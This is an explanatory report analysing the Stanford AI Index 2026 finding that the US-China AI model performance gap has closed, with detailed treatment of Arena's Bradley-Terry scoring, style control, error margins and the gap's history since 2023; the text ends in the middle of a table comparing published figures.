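# Arena scores of the top American and Chinese AI models in the Stanford AI Index 2026

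## What did the AI Index 2026 report about American and Chinese models?

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) that compiles figures on AI research, technical performance, investment, education, law and public opinion. Officials, companies and journalists use it as a reference. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report Released* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists fifteen main findings near the front, and the second opens with the sentence "The U.S.-China AI model performance gap has effectively closed."

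The main evidence for that sentence is a chart of Arena scores. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. A model's Arena score is computed from these votes. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points. Three years earlier, the difference was more than 300 points.

A small staff under editor-in-chief Sha Sajadieh writes the AI Index. A steering committee oversees it, co-chaired by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Most committee members are academics, but Jack Clark works at Anthropic and James Manyika at Google, two companies whose models rank at or near the top of the chart. Stanford HAI does not list Clark or Manyika as a contributor to the technical performance chapter, which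 contains the chart.

### What Arena is and how a battle runs

Arena started as Chatbot Arena, a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, about a week after the site opened. It ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. The project later became a company, LMArena, which changed its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, according to Arena. At that time it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluation services to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

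Arena scores are based on battles, each a comparison of two models that ends in a vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the procedure. A user selects the chat function and types a request, such as one for a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit. The site draws two models, sends both the request and shows her their answers without the models' names. It reveals the names only after she votes for the answer she prefers. For her next request, it draws a new pair.

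Arena users write their own prompts, on any subject. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the full method in *Chatbot Arena*, offered no preset questions because they wanted the variety of real use. They also gave no grading rubric, since they saw little hope of holding a large crowd to one standard, so voters just pick the better answer. Voters who cannot choose may press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep talking to the same two models until they prefer one. Few kept talking in the early data. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange.

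The models are anonymous so that people don't vote for a brand. Chiang and colleagues therefore filtered out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appeared. The site also lets people chat with models they have picked by name, but according to LMArena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the rankings.

No one checks whether the answers are correct. If one draft of the landlord letter confidently cites the wrong law and the other is correct but clumsy, the first may well win, and that vote counts the same as any other. The voters also aren't a representative sample of the world's population. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese.

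Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to compute one score per model from the accumulated battles. A score such as 1,503 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A 39-point lead, for example, corresponds to a particular expected share of wins against the lower-scoring model.

Arena has clear advantages for comparing countries over an ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers can train on a fixed test, deliberately or by accident, and they often test their own models and publish the results. On Arena, the questions are new each time, an outside party collects the votes, and American and Chinese models are scored on the same scale, with results going back to spring 2023. Few other measures cover so long a period without the best models reaching the maximum score.

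### The chart

The chart "Performance of top United States vs. Chinese models on the Arena" appears in the technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It plots Arena scores from May 2023 to early 2026. The score axis is labeled "Elo-like", after the chess rating system that the site first used. One line shows the score of the top American model at each date, and the other shows the score of the top Chinese model. The labels on the American line start with OpenAI's GPT-4 and end with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Those on the Chinese line start with ChatGLM-6B, a small model from Tsinghua University, and end with Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, which The Next Web (2026) identifies as ByteDance's.

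A footnote gives the source as Arena's historical leaderboard, "Public, Style Control On", exported in March 2026. Style control removes the estimated effect of an answer's length and formatting from the scores. Stanford HAI does not define "public", but the term presumably excludes the unreleased models that developers test on the site under codenames.

| | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Country gap |
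|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4, above 1,300 | ChatGLM-6B, below 1,000 | more than 300 points |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 points |

In this report, the country gap is the top American score minus the top Chinese score on the same leaderboard on the same date. Stanford HAI also expresses the March 2026 gap of 39 points as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. The percentage isn't a useful measure, because Arena could add 1,000 points to every score without changing any prediction about which model beats which, and the same 39 points would then be 1.6%.

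"Effectively closed" is a judgement about these numbers, and another comparison in the same chapter shows how much such a judgement depends on the starting point. Stanford HAI compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service or a partner's, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Claude Opus 4.6 also leads this comparison, with a score of 1,503 in March 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scores 1,454, and Stanford HAI describes the 49-point gap as having "reopened".

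The AI Index 2026 describes the 39-point gap between the top American and Chinese models as closed but the 49-point gap between the top closed and open-weight models as reopened, although both are measured on the same scale, in the same month and against the same American model. The open-weight gap had been 7 points in August 2024, so 49 looks like a retreat, while the country gap had once exceeded 300, so 39 looks like convergence. But in February 2025 R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was only 5 points behind the American leader, so the country gap had also reopened since then. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who sees only the headline won't know that they depend on which earlier gap is used for comparison.

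The headline finding is also narrower than much of its coverage suggested. It concerns model performance, and Stanford HAI notes in the same paragraph that the United States still produces more top-tier models and higher-impact patents, while China leads in the volume of publications, citations, patents and industrial robot installations. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, a report for *Fortune*, took the phrase in the title from Stanford's own summary, which referred to "any U.S. lead". The article reports the Arena figures accurately, but its headline extends a finding about two chatbots' ratings to the two countries.

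### The companies

Nearly all the models relevant to this comparison come from five American and six Chinese developers. The scores below are the ones Stanford HAI published for March 2026, where available.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Score, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | 1,503 |
| xAI | United States | Grok | 1,495 |
| Google | United States | Gemini | 1,494 |
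| OpenAI | United States | GPT, o1 | 1,481 |
| Meta | United States | Llama, later Muse | 1,335 |
| ByteDance | China | Dola-Seed | 1,464 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM | 1,454 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | 1,449 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | 1,424 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | – |
| Tencent | China | Hy (Hunyuan) | – |

Four American companies ranked above every Chinese one in that month. The country chart doesn't show this because it includes only the best model from each country. Another chart in the chapter ranks the top fifteen models on the Text leaderboard, Arena's overall ranking for written conversation. Fourteen of them are American, and the other is Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview. A third chart tracks selected companies over time but leaves out ByteDance and Zhipu, so the top Chinese company on it is Alibaba, 54 points behind Anthropic.

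Both American and Chinese companies release open-weight models. The licences listed on Arena show that Zhipu and Alibaba do so, as do OpenAI with its gpt-oss series and Google with Gemma. The strongest open-weight model was American in August 2024, when Meta led, and Chinese by March 2026, when Zhipu did. Companies in both countries also have closed models. Meta now also has a proprietary line, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed, which outscored the best open-weight model, is closed.

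The leading company in each country changes quickly. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena rankings from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the highest Chinese model, in 22nd place. Neither company had its country's top model in the AI Index chart eight months earlier.

### The cautions in the same chapter

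A few pages after the country chart, Stanford HAI warns that Arena voters' preferences may not track correctness and that their prompts may not represent how people use models elsewhere. Voters may also favour an answer for its position on the screen, its length or its style. Stanford HAI recommends using Arena alongside other tests, not as an absolute measure of a model's quality.

The AI Index 2026 also warns that companies can distort the ranking by privately testing several variants of a model before choosing one to release. It adds that some companies receive more of Arena's data than others, and that training on this data can raise a model's ranking without making it more capable in general. Stanford HAI also mentions the 2025 criticism of Meta for tuning special variants of Llama 4 to the leaderboard, which Meta disputed.

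The scores also contain statistical noise. Each has a confidence interval, a range that reflects the limited number of votes, and these ranges overlap for many of the leading models. The top fifteen models spanned only about 46 points in early 2026. The chapter's figures also shift a little with the date of the download. The chart of the top fifteen puts the leading version of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1,510, while the country chart puts it at 1,503. That seven-point difference is small compared with a gap of 300 points, but it matters more for a gap of 39 and is larger than the 5-point gap of February 2025.

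The sentence appears without these warnings in the list of main findings, which is the part most people read. Noise and a preference for long answers could blur or tilt the comparison between American and Chinese models, and whether they do is a question about statistics and the rules for developers who take part. But even a perfectly measured gap would show only a difference in what Arena tests, and the heading that Arena (2026) gives its Text leaderboard is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Whether the 39 points can support a claim about countries therefore depends on both how well Arena measures the gap and what ability the gap reflects.

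## How do votes become a score, and how large is a 39-point gap?

A model that leads another by 39 points on Arena's scale should win about 55.6% of their battles, counting a tie as half a win for each. This figure comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from pairwise comparisons that statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. LMArena chose it because it has a long record with such comparisons, is quick to compute and is easy to extend.

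### From points to expected results

Under Bradley–Terry, the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If d is the first model's score minus the second's, the first model's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the scores are equal, d is 0, the power of ten is 1 and P is one half. When d is 400, the power of ten is 0.1 and P is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which means odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. For the gap between the top American and Chinese models in March 2026, d is 39, the power of ten is 0.799 and P is 1/1.799, or 55.6%, which means odds of about five to four.

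The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess. Chiang and colleagues use the constant e instead of 10 and omit the 400, which gives the same curve in different units.

The same arithmetic works for the other gaps that Stanford HAI reports:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected result for the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Top American and Chinese models, February 2025 | 5 | 50.7% |
| Top closed and open-weight models, August 2024 | 7 | 51.0% |
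| Top American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 39 | 55.6% |
| Top closed and open-weight models, March 2026 | 49 | 57.0% |
| Top American and Chinese models, May 2023 | at least 322 | at least 86% |

The last row is a lower limit because Stanford HAI gives OpenAI's top model 1,322 points in early 2023 but plots ChatGLM-6B somewhere below 1,000 without giving its exact score.

For small gaps, each point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the higher-rated model's chance of winning a battle. Someone who ran twenty battles between the top American and Chinese models of March 2026 would, on average, prefer the American model in eleven and the Chinese model in nine, and would have trouble telling from those results which was ahead. In May 2023, they would have preferred the top American model in at least seventeen of twenty, on average.

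### Fitting all the scores at once

Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose that models A, B and C have had 100 battles per pair. A won 60 of its battles with B, B won 60 of its battles with C, and A won 75 of its battles with C. A 60% share of wins implies a lead of about 70 points, so the first two results would put A about 141 points above C, but the direct result between A and C implies a lead of 191. No set of scores matches all three results, and the best fit puts A 86 points above B and B 86 points above C. The formula then predicts 62 wins for A over B, 62 for B over C and 73 for A over C. These predictions match each model's total number of wins but not the results of the individual pairings.

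The country gap is therefore based on how Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview did against every other model on the site, as well as against each other. The method would produce a gap even if Arena had never paired the two.

Chess federations use the same curve with a different procedure. Under the Elo system, each game changes only the ratings of the two players in it:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

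The constant K limits how much a score can change after one game. If K is 4 and a model with a 39-point lead wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.556), or 1.8 points. If it loses, it drops 2.2 points. Recent games weigh more than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline.

Arena used Elo from its launch until December 2023. Its developers explained the change in *New models & Elo system update* (2023). The Elo ratings had been unstable, so the team had averaged them over 1,000 random orderings of the same battles. Arena has the full record of battles, so it doesn't need to update the ratings after each one. Most AI models also stay the same after release, so an old battle is as informative as a new one. Average ratings barely changed after the switch, but the error estimates became more accurate. The word "Elo" still appears in much of the coverage, where it now refers to the shape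 of the curve, not to how Arena computes the scores.

### Ties

The original Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent version that counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. A vote for "both are bad" has the same effect as a tie.

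An expected result of 55.6% therefore combines outright wins with half of the ties. If 30% of battles ended in ties, it would correspond to 40.6% wins and 29.4% losses. How ties are counted also affects the size of the gap. If they were left out of this example, the same votes would give the leader 58% of the remaining battles and a lead of about 56 points instead of 39. Neither number is wrong, but a tie can mean that the question was too easy to separate the models. Counting such a tie as evidence of equal strength makes the gap look smaller than it would be on harder questions.

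### Which votes count, and for how much

Arena removes some votes before calculating scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter for repetitive prompts, which discards about 10% of votes, and another for prompts such as "What is your name?", which affects fewer than 4%. Since September 2025, a third filter has excluded people whose votes look arbitrary. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on a leaderboard.

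Arena pairs some models far more often than others, so a model's score could depend partly on which opponents the site gave it. To correct for this, Arena gives less weight to battles between frequently paired models. Chiang and colleagues already used this kind of weighting in 2024, and Arena revised the weights in July 2025. The revision widened the error margins because a few battles between rarely paired models now count for more.

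Outsiders can check much of this. LMArena has published the software that computes all its leaderboards, along with part of the voting data.

### Style control

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and bullet points, so two models of equal substance can get different scores if one writes more. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction for this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The software uses the votes to estimate the effect of each term and the models' scores together.

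The differences are relative. For length, the term is the first answer's length minus the second's, divided by the sum of the two. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) therefore gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

Suppose the votes show that, across all models, being twice as long as its rival helps an answer as much as a 30-point lead would. A model that leads by 50 points before the correction, and always writes twice as much as its opponents, would lead by about 20 after it. In the real data, Li and colleagues found that length had a much larger effect than any of the three kinds of formatting. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

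Stanford HAI used scores with style control on, so the 55.6% is the leader's predicted share of votes when the two answers are similar in length and formatting. The leader's actual share on the site could be higher or lower.

Style control was optional at first but had become the default for ordinary chat by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that its search leaderboard would return to plain Bradley–Terry because style seemed to work differently in search. The default probably changed in the first half of 2025, because Arena's log of method changes, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for this. In early 2025, the site may therefore have shown different scores, and a different country gap, from those in Stanford HAI's chart for the same dates.

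Li and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is their observational data, in which length and quality can have a common cause. A model that reasons through a problem step by step will write more and be right more often. The regression may then count some of its quality as style and deduct points it deserved. The correction can also remove too little of the effect of style. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* proposed adding emojis and emotional tone to the list of style features, and other voter preferences still affect the scores.

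Arena used the same technique again on 12 May 2026. It had begun converting 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and people in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added two terms to adjust for these effects. The added battles contain longer and harder prompts and more programming, and they have no ties, because Arena discards the vote when a user skips. Stanford HAI exported its data in March, before these votes counted, so a 39-point gap in March 2026 comes from a slightly different mix of questions and votes than a 39-point gap in November 2026.

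### Why 2.7% has no fixed meaning

The 2.7% depends on where the scale starts, which Arena has to choose because the votes don't determine it. Arena multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them resemble chess ratings, which it calls "purely cosmetic". Huang and colleagues describe a further shift that fixes the score of one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114.

Other choices are just as valid. The sample output in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published software, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124 points, a score that would leave it far down the current leaderboard. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had 1,201 points on the site in December 2023 but has about 1,322 in the data Stanford HAI exported in 2026, although the model had not changed.

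Moving the zero changes the percentage but not the gap in points or the expected result:

| Change to every score | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview | Gap in points | Gap in % | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 39 | 61% | 55.6% |

The choice of zero affects how to interpret the AI Index's percentages. Stanford HAI writes that the gap between the two countries fluctuated over the past year but stayed "in the single digits", meaning below 10%. At scores around 1,400, 10% is 140 points, and a model that far ahead should win 69% of its battles, which few people would describe as near parity. The same gap in points also becomes a smaller percentage as scores rise. The percentage also depends on which model's score is the denominator, which is probably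 why the 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models appears as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in its text.

### The margin of error

Each score on the leaderboard has a margin, such as ±4. LMArena's software computes 95% intervals by default. If Arena repeatedly collected new votes from the same kind of people on the same kind of prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give. Until July 2025, Arena calculated the margins by recomputing the scores on many random resamples of the votes. It now uses a formula, which gave almost identical margins in its tests.

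In the figures IT之家 published for the week ending 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 ±10 from 4,262 votes, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model, scored 1,488 ±4 from 44,364 votes. The difference is 39 points, coincidentally the same as in March.

The margin of error for the gap is larger than either model's margin but smaller than their sum, because the two errors sometimes partly cancel. If the errors are independent, it is the square root of 10² + 4², or about 11 points. The gap is then 39 ±11, or between 28 and 50 points, and the expected result for Gemini is between 54% and 57%. The whole range for the gap is well above zero, so chance variation in the votes does not explain the American lead on that leaderboard.

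The errors in the two scores are not fully independent, because both scores come from one fit and use battles with many of the same opponents. The weekly table lacks the figure needed to correct for this, so ±11 is approximate.

Much smaller gaps are harder to establish. If two scores each have a margin of error of ±4 points, which takes about 45,000 votes per model, the margin on their difference is almost ±6. A 5-point lead, like that of OpenAI's o1 over DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, would be within that margin. If two models met only each other and never tied, about 300 votes would reduce the margin of error to 39 points, but reducing it to 5 points would take more than 18,000.

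The published margins don't cover another source of error in the country gap. The gap is the highest American score minus the highest Chinese score, and the highest of several noisy scores is more likely to be too high than too low. This error is usually larger for a new model with few votes. In the November figures, the second-placed model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 1,520 ±5 from 27,193 votes. With Argon as the American entry, the gap would have been 32 points. The top four Chinese models were within 6 points of each other and their intervals overlapped, so it is unclear which was best, but the gap would be much the same with any of them.

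Arena now shows this kind of uncertainty in its rankings. Beside each model's position, it lists a "rank spread", the best and worst positions consistent with the intervals.

### One scale, stable models and stable voters

Bradley–Terry assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the results of every pairing. But if one model is better at programming and another at writing letters, which of them scores higher depends on how many people ask for each. A single scale also can't represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues accept that the formula may be wrong in such ways, so they compute their margins with the "sandwich" estimate, which remains valid even then. The margins describe how precisely Arena has measured the best-fitting single score, but not how well a single score describes the models.

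Arena also assumes that each model stays the same. Companies can change a model without notice, so Arena tries to list each version separately. When it first split GPT-4 into its March and June 2023 versions, the older one scored 1,201 points and the newer one 1,152, a difference of 49. Besides a real decline, the developers considered that the site's users might have changed over the summer, or that the older version might have benefited from never having faced newer competitors. To test this, they brought the older version back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. This early result was evidence against both explanations, but it was not conclusive.

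The third assumption is that voters keep the same standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena votes on models that stayed the same over many months and finds that voters became pickier. Rising standards are a limited problem for the country gap because each vote compares two answers to the same prompt, and a pickier voter is harder on both. But pickier voters may also choose "both are bad" more often, which counts as a tie and would pull the scores closer together.

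Changes in what people ask are more serious, because they can favour one model over another. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* looked for such changes in 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, and the new battles of May 2026 changed the mix of prompts again. Comparisons across long periods are affected most. The models of 2023 and 2026 have few or no battles in common, so a chain of intermediate models has to connect them, and each link reflects the habits of voters at the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that removing models from the site can make rankings unreliable, partly because it weakens these links. Measuring the gap between countries on a single date requires a much shorter chain than measuring how much either country's models have improved since 2023.

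### How few votes can change first place?

Huang and colleagues tested how much the rankings depend on individual votes. In sets of votes that Arena had released, they used an approximation to find the votes that most influenced the order, then removed them and recomputed all the scores. Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 changed which model ranked first.

The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, with almost equal scores. The second-placed one had lost a battle to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and another to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Bradley–Terry gives such upsets a very low probability, so each one lowers the favourite's score much more than a loss to a close rival would. Removing those two votes moved the second-placed model into first.

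The researchers applied the same test to other rankings, including two from sports:

| Data | Votes or games | Removals needed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
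| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, the most robust of these, uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, and Huang and colleagues think that both help. It also compares only six models, which leaves less room for a near-tie at the top. The basketball result suggests that rankings can be fragile even without anonymous internet voters. Just 17 of more than 100,000 NBA games decided which team came first, although there was no doubt about who won each game.

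These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes. Two random votes would almost never have mattered. Random noise has a milder effect. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

A ranking is most fragile where scores are close, and a gap of 39 points is not close. Gemini 4 Carbon received 4,262 votes. If we assume for simplicity that its opponents were all as strong as it was, it won half of its battles. Lowering its score by 39 points would then require deleting about 430 of its wins, a tenth of all its votes, while keeping every defeat. Lowering it by 5 points would require deleting only about 60 wins.

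## Why was the gap so wide in 2023, and how did it narrow by January 2025?

The gap of more than 300 points in May 2023 was between GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship, and ChatGLM-6B, a small research model from Tsinghua University in Beijing. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size. ChatGLM-6B was an open-weight model for Chinese and English with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It was the Chinese model in the comparison because Arena's first leaderboards included no other model from a Chinese company or university.

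### Who took part in May 2023

On the first leaderboard, dated 3 May 2023, the top American model led the top Chinese model by 184 points. Zheng and colleagues ranked Vicuna-13B, which Arena's own developers had built from Meta's LLaMA, first with 1,169 points and ChatGLM-6B fifth with 985. All nine models were open-weight, so GPT-4 was not included.

A week later the gap had nearly doubled, to 356 points. LMSYS, the Berkeley-led research group that ran the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude had joined. The gap grew because the best closed American models entered and no closed Chinese model did, while neither country's technology changed much that week.

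Baidu introduced its closed chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, but it is missing from that table of 13 models, from the table of 17 in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), and from the later 2023 tables discussed below. LMSYS invited developers to supply access to their models and warned that it lacked the computing power to run every model people requested. It didn't mention Ernie Bot, so we don't know whether Baidu declined, never heard of the site or was never asked. Arena's change log, which starts in July 2025, has its first Ernie entry on 7 November 2025.

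Including more Chinese models could have narrowed the May 2023 gap but not widened it, because adding a model can't lower a country's best score if the other models' scores stay the same. How much the gap would have narrowed depends on how Arena's voters would have rated Ernie Bot, and there are no votes to show that.

The gap also reflects model size. In the table of 25 May, GPT-4 had 1,225 points and ChatGLM-6B had 921, a gap of 304. Vicuna-7B, an American model of about the same size as ChatGLM-6B, had 1,007, which was 218 points below GPT-4 but only 86 above ChatGLM-6B. ChatGLM-6B also scored 55 points higher than Dolly-V2-12B, a model twice its size from the American company Databricks. Most of the gap therefore reflects the difference between a flagship and a small open-weight model, which existed within the United States as well, though these scores don't show that China had a model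 to match GPT-4 in 2023.

The language of the prompts probably widened the gap a little. Most prompts were in English, and LMSYS found that ChatGLM-6B did better when only non-English conversations were counted. LMSYS attributed this to the model's training data.

### New models or new entrants?

The gap stayed above 300 points until August 2023 and then fell quickly, according to tables published that year. The June figures come from LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023), and the August figures come from a leaderboard file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (2023).

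| Table | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Country gap | Expected result for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | Vicuna-13B, 1,169 | ChatGLM-6B, 985 | 184 | 74% |
| 10 May 2023 | GPT-4, 1,274 | ChatGLM-6B, 918 | 356 | 89% |
| 25 May 2023 | GPT-4, 1,225 | ChatGLM-6B, 921 | 304 | 85% |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, 1,227 | ChatGLM-6B, 905 | 322 | 86% |
| 2 August 2023 | GPT-4, 1,206 | ChatGLM-6B, 900 | 306 | 85% |
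| 16 November 2023 | GPT-4-Turbo, 1,210 | Qwen-14B-Chat, 1,030 | 180 | 74% |
| 7 December 2023 | GPT-4-Turbo, 1,217 | Yi-34B-Chat, 1,102 | 115 | 66% |

The individual scores are hard to compare from one row to the next. ChatGLM-6B lost 85 points between 3 May and 2 August although its weights were fixed. Arena still used Elo, in which the winner of a battle gains the points the loser loses, so older models' scores fall when strong new models join. LMSYS noted that the scores of all the open models had fallen after GPT-4 and the other closed models joined.

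The table of 16 November, also from Hugging Face (2023), avoids this problem because it has several generations of Chinese models in one set of scores:

| Chinese model | Developer | Parameters | Score | Gap to GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Tsinghua | 6 billion | 871 | 339 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Tsinghua | 6 billion | 918 | 292 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Tsinghua | 6 billion | 970 | 240 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba | 14 billion | 1,030 | 180 |

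If ChatGLM-6B had still been the best Chinese model, the gap in November would have been 339 points. Newer models reduced it by 159 points. Of these, 99 came from two successors to ChatGLM-6B of the same size, which is about the clearest evidence in the record of models improving. The other 60 came from Qwen-14B-Chat, which was more than twice as large and whose developer hadn't been on the earlier leaderboards.

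Three weeks later, Yi-34B-Chat, a 34-billion-parameter model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, cut the gap to 115 points. Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry ratings in the same update, but that explains little of the change. The scores of WizardLM-70B, Vicuna-33B, Llama-2-70B and Zephyr-7B, which appear in both tables, each moved by only 3 or 4 points, while Yi-34B-Chat scored 72 points higher than Qwen-14B-Chat had in November.

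Alibaba released Qwen-14B-Chat in September 2023, and 01.AI released Yi-34B-Chat in November, so the narrowing in late 2023 did not come from older Chinese systems joining Arena. But some of it may still reflect which systems were missing from Arena earlier that year. If Ernie Bot or another closed system was already much better than ChatGLM-6B in May, the first 50 or 100 points of the narrowing came from progress that Chinese developers had already made and Arena had not measured. The size of this effect can't be estimated without votes on those systems.

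The top American score barely rose in the meantime. In the December scores, GPT-4-Turbo was only 16 points above the March version of GPT-4, so almost any good new Chinese model would have narrowed the gap.

By then, Chinese open-weight models had also caught up with American ones. *New models & Elo system update* lists the best American one, Tulu-2-DPO-70B from the Allen Institute for AI, at 1,105 points, 3 more than China's Yi-34B-Chat, which has half as many parameters. It describes both as close to GPT-3.5. Almost all of the remaining 115-point gap was the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight models from either country.

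### Both lines climb in 2024

Over the next year, the best models of both countries improved a lot, but the Chinese ones improved faster. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the gap between them at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart based on that edition, gives the same gaps as 103 and 23 points.

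The 2025 edition doesn't name the top Chinese model of January 2024, but the two figures for the gap identify it fairly well. If the gap of 103 points was 9.26% of the Chinese score, that score was about 1,112 and the American one about 1,215. The most likely candidate is Yi-34B-Chat, which had 1,102 points in December 2023 and 1,110 in an April 2024 table on Hugging Face. By February 2025, the top American score had risen by about 170 points to 1,385 and the top Chinese score by about 250 points to 1,362, so the gap shrank by 80 points. Any shift of the whole scale between those dates would change both rises but not the change in the gap.

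The period between those dates is less clear. The Chinese line in the 2026 edition's chart has a label for GLM-4-0520, which probably dates from 20 May 2024, judging by its name. Its developer, Zhipu, grew out of the Tsinghua research group that ChatGLM-6B also came from. Zhipu sold access to the model and did not publish its size, so by mid-2024 the Chinese models in the comparison were no longer all open-weight. The next label on the American line after GPT-4 is o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024 as its first model designed to reason at length before answering.

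Stanford HAI gives no score for GLM-4-0520 or o1-preview. It names o1-preview as one of the models that reopened the gap between closed and open-weight models after August 2024. The gap between American and Chinese models probably widened then too, since a jump in the best American score widens it unless a Chinese model jumps at the same time. The AI Index has no Arena score for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released a week after o1-preview, or for DeepSeek-V3, which the 2025 edition dates to 27 December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a DeepSeek model was the top Chinese entry when the 2025 edition's chart ended.

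Changes in who took part in Arena can explain less of the narrowing in 2024 than in 2023. More Chinese developers had models on the site, but the model that brought the gap down to 23 points was new. The gap between American and Chinese models also shrank over the year on exam-style tests, which developers can run without joining Arena.

DeepSeek's model was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one, so the 2025 edition's chart of countries and its chart of closed and open-weight models end with the same scores, 1,385 and 1,362. Both charts compare the same two models at that point, so the matching results aren't two separate signs of convergence.

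### Why the published figures disagree

Different publications give different gaps for the same month:

| Date | Source | Country gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Arena's tables of 10 and 25 May 2023 | 356 and 304 |
| May 2023 | AI Index 2026 | at least 322 |
| "Three years ago", in a post of May 2026 | Arena | 278 |
| February 2025 | AI Index 2025 | 23 |
| February 2025 | AI Index 2026 | 5 |

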